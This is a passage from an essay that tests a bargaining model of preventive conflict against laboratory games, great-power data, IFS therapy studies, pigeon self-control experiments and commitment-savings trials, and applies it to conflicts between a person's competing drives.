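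These truces combine two of the arrangements above. The feared part limits its own rise, and the protector keeps the power to resist if the feared part breaks its promise. Each step is small and easy to check, but there is no outside enforcer. Schwartz compares the Self to a mediator who helps two sides see that they have mutual interests and "distorted images of each other". If that is right, the original conflict came from a misunderstanding, and better information can end it. A mediator would help the young Russian less, because his two drives already understand each other.

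The evidence for IFS is limited, and it does not separate the effect of these agreements from the rest of the therapy. Brownstone, Hunsicker and Greene (2024), in *Internal Family Systems*, count only three studies that gave IFS some support about thirty years after it was developed. They also warn that encouraging people to divide themselves into parts could harm those who have trouble telling what is real, including people with psychosis.

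*Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems* (Ally, Tobiasz Veltz and colleagues, 2026) followed 30 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder through a sixteen-week online group programme with some individual sessions. Symptoms fell among the 24 who completed the study, and patients who gained more self-compassion and distance from their thoughts tended to improve more. But the study compared patients only with their own earlier scores, so other causes could explain the improvement. Another small trial, *A pilot study of an online group-based Internal Family Systems intervention*, tested whether the method was practical for people who also had problems with drugs or alcohol. Seventy per cent completed enough sessions and the final assessments, though participants had only a mildly clear idea of how the programme would help with substance use. Neither study tested whether a feared part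 that agrees to hold back does so once the protector has stepped aside.

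## Checking the prediction against experiments and observed behaviour

Testing the theory requires comparing situations, because a count of fights would include those started out of anger or over an offer that seems unfair. In the running example, D has reason to strike if R's chance of winning will rise from 0.2 to 0.8 next year, but not if it will rise only to 0.4 and D can get the best credible terms. The reason also disappears if a struggle would destroy 40 per cent of future benefits instead of 20. A good test would change the size or speed of an expected shift, or how much fighting would destroy, and hold everything else constant.

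The declining side must also expect the shift, and fighting must be able to prevent it. Laboratory games between people can meet most of these requirements, while historical records of states meet fewer. Studies of self-control are the most relevant to drives but are the weakest tests, because they rarely involve a lasting shift in influence.

### Rising and declining players

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) came closest to a direct test in *Preventive Wars*, with 470 students at a Chinese university. Their game has two stages, with 10 tokens to divide in each. The rising player makes an offer, and the declining player accepts it or fights. A fight in either stage decides who gets all 20 tokens and costs each player 5. The declining player wins a fight with a probability of 0.8 in the first stage and 0.3 in the second.

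Fighting at once is worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. A fight in the second stage is worth only 0.3 × 20 − 5 = 1, so a rising player who has already handed over the first 10 tokens does not need to offer any more. The declining player can therefore count on at most 10 tokens from peace, so he should fight.

The students played twenty rounds, usually with a new partner each time. The next table gives the results for seven versions of the game.

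| Version | Value of fighting at once | Prediction | Share who fought at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard game | 11 | fight | 56.6% |
| Declining player starts with a 0.7 chance | 9 | peace | 41.0% |
| Rising player's offers are binding | 11 | peace | 44.3% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens each | 7 | peace | 26.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 token each | 15 | fight | 71.8% |
| Players can chat first | 11 | fight | 28.9% |
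| Same partner in every round | 11 | fight | 37.4% |

Taken literally, the theory predicts that everyone fights in some versions and nobody fights in others. The observed differences were much smaller, but changes in the odds, the cost and the ability to make binding offers all moved behaviour in the predicted direction.

In the second row, the declining player's chance of winning falls by 0.4 instead of 0.5, but he also starts out weaker. Abbink and colleagues interpret this row as the effect of the smaller shift in power, although the weaker start alone accounts for the different prediction. Even if his chance fell only from 0.8 to 0.75, he would still do better to fight at once, for 11 tokens, than in the second stage, for 10. The comparison suggests that people weigh a fight now against the best peace they can expect, but it does not establish that larger shifts cause more conflict.

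The version with binding offers tests the commitment problem more cleanly, because its odds and costs are the same as in the standard game. Conflict fell by about 12 percentage points. It might have fallen further if the rising players had offered enough, but 42 per cent of their total offers were below the 11 tokens that the declining player could expect from a fight. Declining players fought after 60 per cent of these low offers and after 32 per cent of the others. Being able to make binding offers did not raise the rising players' average earnings, because some offered too little to prevent a fight and others offered more than necessary.

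The cost of fighting made the largest difference. When the rising player offered the whole first stage, 65 per cent of declining players fought if fighting cost 1 token, but only 8 per cent did if it cost 9. This fits the theory, but players who never thought about the second stage would also fight less often if fighting cost more.

Some of the fighting was not preventive. In the standard game, declining players who had kept the peace in the first stage fought in 11 per cent of second stages, when fighting was worth only one token and no further power shift was coming. They did so almost only when the two offers together came to less than half of the 20 tokens, so they may have been reacting to unfairness. Fairness may also explain why many players accepted 10 tokens, an equal share of the total, when fighting was worth 11, although a dislike of risk could explain this too.

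Talking halved the rate of conflict, although the theory gives no reason for it to help, since nothing said in the chat was binding. Many pairs settled on an equal division, either by giving the declining player the whole first stage or by splitting both stages. An offer of 5 tokens in the first stage led to a fight 31 per cent of the time after a chat and 66 per cent without one. Successive selves cannot chat, although Schwartz's therapy sessions attempt something similar between parts. Playing with the same partner is a more natural comparison for drives, which interact every day.

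Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, also found that a commitment problem sharply increased conflict in the laboratory. When power was about to shift, adding private information made no significant difference. This supports Powell's decision to study conflict between fully informed parties, at least when power is shifting.

*Pre-Analysis Plan* (Dong and Huang, 2026) describes an experiment that would vary the speed of the shift more directly. In its game, economic integration increases the total to be divided but also makes the rising side stronger sooner, and the declining side can slow the rise with sanctions. Because integration changes both the total and the speed, either could cause a difference in conflict.

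### A longer future

Tingley tested the claim that patience can make conflict more likely. He recruited 72 students to play Fearon's game, in which the rising player's chance of winning is 0.3 in the first period and 0.7 in every later one. Fighting reduces each player's payoff by 0.2 of one period's benefits. After each period, the game continued with a probability of 0.7 for half of the students and 0.3 for the other half.

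This probability replaces δ in Fearon's condition, δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². At a probability of 0.7, the left side is 0.19 and the right side is 0.018, so the declining player should reject any first offer. At 0.3, the left side is −0.09 and the right side is 0.098, so an acceptable offer exists. The students played against a series of partners, then went through the whole series again.

| First offers rejected | Game likely to continue | Game likely to end |
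|---|---|---|
| First series, all offers | 54% | 55% |
| Second series, all offers | 63% | 51% |
| First series, offers of at least 0.7 | 43% | 24% |
| Second series, offers of at least 0.7 | 61% | 35% |

The difference for all offers in the second series could be due to chance (p = 0.08 in a one-sided test). The result for generous offers is more convincing, and it is also more relevant because a declining player who rejects a generous offer is probably not just offended by it. Under the theory, he should accept about 0.73 of the first period's benefits when the future is short. Most declining players did accept offers of 0.7 or more in that case, but most rejected them when the future was long.

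Tingley did not vary the size of the shift, so his experiment tests only the role of the future. He varied how long the game was likely to last, not how much the students cared about later rewards. The two are equivalent in the model but may not be in a person, since a craving that gives no weight to next month differs from a patient wish that may not last until then.

Players seem to act on a preventive motive more often as they gain experience. Tingley's two groups already differed in how they responded to generous offers in the first series, and the gap widened in the second, when students with a long future rejected more offers than before. Declining players in Abbink and colleagues' standard game also rejected inadequate offers more often in later rounds. If people need practice to recognise a preventive motive, drives that compete every weekend should follow the model better than drives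 facing a single change, such as the Russian's inheritance.

### Fights that leave the shift in place

Jiang, Villeval and colleagues (2025), in *War and Peace*, studied a gradual shift in power. They paired 296 students for 21 periods, during which one player's strength in each pair rose from 0.2 to 0.8 in steps of 0.03. In each period, the two could share the benefits equally, or either could challenge the other. A challenge destroyed a tenth of that period's benefits and divided the rest according to strength. The challenger also paid a hundredth of the period's benefits.

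These numbers resemble the running example, but the game is closer to the contest between hunger and a diet. It does not test prevention, because a challenge settles only the current period and the rising player keeps getting stronger whatever happens. At the start, the established player gets 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.01 = 0.71 of the benefits by challenging and 0.5 by sharing, so he gains by challenging even if he expects no shift.

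In theory, the established player should challenge in the first eight periods and the rising player in the last eight, so that 76 per cent of periods involve conflict. The actual rate was

- 74 per cent when the benefits shrank from period to period
- 68 per cent when they stayed the same
- 58 per cent when they grew.

The trend should have made no difference, because the cost of a challenge and the gain from it were always the same fraction of the benefits. Jiang and colleagues suggest that established players held back when they expected the other player to show restraint in return later. That restraint is worth more when the benefits are growing, because the other player will be the stronger one when there is most to share.

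If drives behave the same way, a person may find it easier to keep a truce between two of them while life is improving. An early fight may also make later ones more likely. Pairs that fought in the first period had conflict in 78 per cent of later periods, compared with 38 per cent for pairs that began peacefully. This does not prove that the first fight caused the later ones, because some students may have been quarrelsome throughout.

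None of these experiments tests Krainin's condition. A test would need some players to face a fast rise in a rival's power and others to face a slow rise of the same total size that a fight could stop permanently.

### How fast great powers rise

Krainin cites Powell's figures on how quickly power has shifted between states. From 1816 to 1990, the largest shift between two great powers in a single year was 6.8 per cent. Only 0.73 per cent of pairs that were not at war had an annual change above 5 per cent.

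This is far too slow for the one-step account. In Krainin's own example, a state with a one-in-three chance of winning had to become 82 per cent stronger in one period, a rise of about 27 percentage points, before war was certain. Even if we read the record shift of 6.8 per cent as 6.8 percentage points, it could make war certain in one step only if the war destroyed less than about 5 per cent of all future benefits. If great powers have fought preventive wars over ordinary growth, they must have been looking more than a year ahead.

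The multi-period account does better, but a rival would have to keep up a record pace of growth for over a decade, so the account can explain some wars between great powers but hardly most of them. If the same state's chance of winning grew by 6.8 per cent of its current value every year, the state would be almost certain to win after about seventeen years. With δ at 0.96, its largest discounted gain would be about 0.17, which is less than the 0.25 needed to make war certain if war destroys a fifth of all benefits. War would become certain if it destroyed less than about 14 per cent. It would also become certain if both states were more patient, with δ at 0.98, because thirteen years of such growth would then be enough.

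The figures do not show whether faster shifts led to more wars, so they do not test the prediction on their own. Recorded shifts are also an incomplete measure, because if a state fights early and wins, its rival's rise never happens and is missing from the data. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* makes the related point that a test must measure the shifts leaders expected as well as those that took place.

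As Debs and Monteiro argued, sudden shifts in power often come from decisions rather than growth. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* contrasts the rise of Japan and Germany in the 1980s with Iran's nuclear programme. Both countries' economies grew quickly relative to the American one, but neither country built a powerful military, and the United States never treated them as a security threat. Iran was not catching up economically, yet a nuclear weapon would have transformed its position. The contrast fits the theory, although Japan and West Germany were also American allies, which would have reassured the United States even if they had grown faster.

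The great-power cases give a reason to ask how fast influence really changes among drives. A person's circumstances can change much more in a year than the balance between two large countries. The adoption of the line-item veto by majorities that expected to lose power soon is a closer parallel, though the statistical support for that pattern was modest.

### Pigeons that removed a temptation

In laboratory work on a single animal, the competing parties are its preferences at different moments. Rachlin and Green's classic experiment, reported in 1972, gave pigeons a choice between two seconds of access to grain immediately and four seconds of access after a four-second wait. The pigeons invariably took the smaller reward. The researchers then added an earlier choice between two keys. After equal delays, one key led to the same two options and the other led to the larger reward only.

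When the added delay was short, the birds kept both options open and then took the smaller reward, but when it was long, they chose the key that removed the temptation. Ainslie's formula explains the switch. If k is 1 per second, the smaller reward is worth 2 at the moment it becomes available, and the larger one is worth 4/5 = 0.8. Ten seconds earlier, they are worth 2/11 = 0.18 and 4/15 = 0.27, so the larger reward is worth more.

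In an experiment published in 1974, Ainslie gave pigeons a small immediate reward if they pecked a key and a larger delayed one if they did not. Most of them pecked on more than 95 per cent of trials. He then let them peck an earlier key that stopped the tempting one from becoming available. Three of the ten birds did so consistently, but not when the earlier peck had no effect on the later choice, which suggests that they were not pecking simply because they liked that key better. The other seven did not learn to protect the larger reward.

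A restriction does not always work. In *Commitment using punishment* (1996), pigeons could choose a path on which they would be punished for taking the smaller reward. They chose this path more often when the later choice was further away, but occasionally took the smaller reward anyway and were punished. The Russian's deed of gift, which gives the land away if he takes too much of the income, could fail in the same way if his later self exceeds the limit and loses the land.

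These birds acted against a preference that they would soon have, which is part of what a preventive motive requires. But the temptation returned at the same strength on every trial, so the experiments did not involve a rival drive whose influence was growing. The restriction also lasted only seconds, so the birds gave up very little when they removed the option.

Pigeons can also be very bad at accepting a loss now to avoid a larger one later. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* describes an experiment by Mazur in which pigeons chose between making 5 pecks after 6 seconds and making more pecks after 20. They accepted up to 30 pecks to put off the work by 14 seconds. An animal with this preference would put off a struggle even if delay made it much harder.

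### People who accept a restriction

People also change their minds while they wait. In *Restricting Temptations*, a pair of laboratory studies with 58 and 20 participants, people could choose to wait for a larger reward but could still take a smaller one at any time. A substantial number chose to wait and then gave up, more often when the wait was long. They knew from the start how long the wait would be and could have taken the smaller reward immediately, so giving up partway left them worse off than if they had never waited.

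Someone who foresees this might give something up to remove the smaller reward. Two field experiments in the Philippines measured how many people would do so when given the chance. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) offered bank clients an account that locked their savings until a date or an amount they chose. It paid no extra interest, so clients got only the restriction in return. Twenty-eight per cent accepted. After a year, average savings had grown considerably more among the clients who received the offer, including those who declined it, than in a comparison group.

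Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers an account into which they could pay their own money for six months. Smokers who then failed a urine test for nicotine lost the money to charity. Eleven per cent signed up. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who did not receive it, and a similar difference appeared in surprise tests after a year.

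The figures show that willingness to restrict oneself is far from universal, even among people with an obvious temptation. They don't establish that most people have no internal conflict worth acting on, because a smoker may decline for other reasons. He may not foresee that his resolve will weaken, or he may foresee it so clearly that he expects to lose the deposit. He may be short of money. Or his wish to smoke may already be the stronger one when the bank's representative calls, so that his wish to quit is too weak to make him sign.

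Neither experiment varied an expected shift in influence. A closer test would be to offer the smoking contract to people about to start working in a bar and to similar people who were not, then repeat the offer with different deposits. The theory predicts that people about to start the bar job would accept more often, and that fewer people would accept as the deposit rises.

### Changing preferences without a failed bargain

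A simpler explanation for all these restrictions is that a person expects to want something different later, dislikes what she would then choose, and removes the option. This explanation involves no bargaining between her current and later preferences, so it doesn't depend on a bargain failing.

This explanation is sufficient for the pigeons. The discount curve predicts that they will prefer the larger reward in advance and the smaller one at the last moment, which explains why they remove the temptation. The explanation also fits the Philippine savings experiment, in which women who were more impatient about immediate sums of money than about distant ones were significantly more likely to open the locked account. This would be expected if they were guarding against a change in their preferences.

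The bargaining model can fit these cases if we assume that the later preference cannot promise anything, but then the bargaining adds nothing to the explanation. Also, in the power-shift model, D has no preventive reason to suppress a rival whose strength is constant. Yet the pigeons and savers restricted themselves even though nobody had told them that the temptation would grow.

An expected increase in temptation would not separate the two explanations. If a casino is about to open on a gambler's street, he has more reason to bar himself from it, whether he wants to escape a bad bargain between his drives or only expects to gamble too much. Offering him a binding monthly limit would not separate them either. Under both explanations, he might prefer the limit to a complete ban because it would prevent the worst losses and still allow him an occasional evening out.

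Bargaining is distinctive in that the tempting drive adjusts its behaviour to avoid being suppressed. Suppose a man bets every Saturday and regrets it every Sunday. On a Friday, researchers tell him that from this Sunday he will be able to bar himself from all betting for a year with one phone call. If his Saturday wish to bet is only a passing preference, the offer should not affect what he stakes the next day. If that wish is also sensitive to later Saturdays and can in effect strike a bargain, he should stake less, because a heavy loss would make him more likely to call.

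A warning about gambling losses might by itself make people more careful, so the researchers would have to give a second group an equally prominent warning but no phone number to call. They should also compare the two groups' stakes on the first Saturday, before anyone has had a chance to use the ban. If the group with the phone number bet less, that would be evidence that one drive had made a concession to avoid being suppressed.
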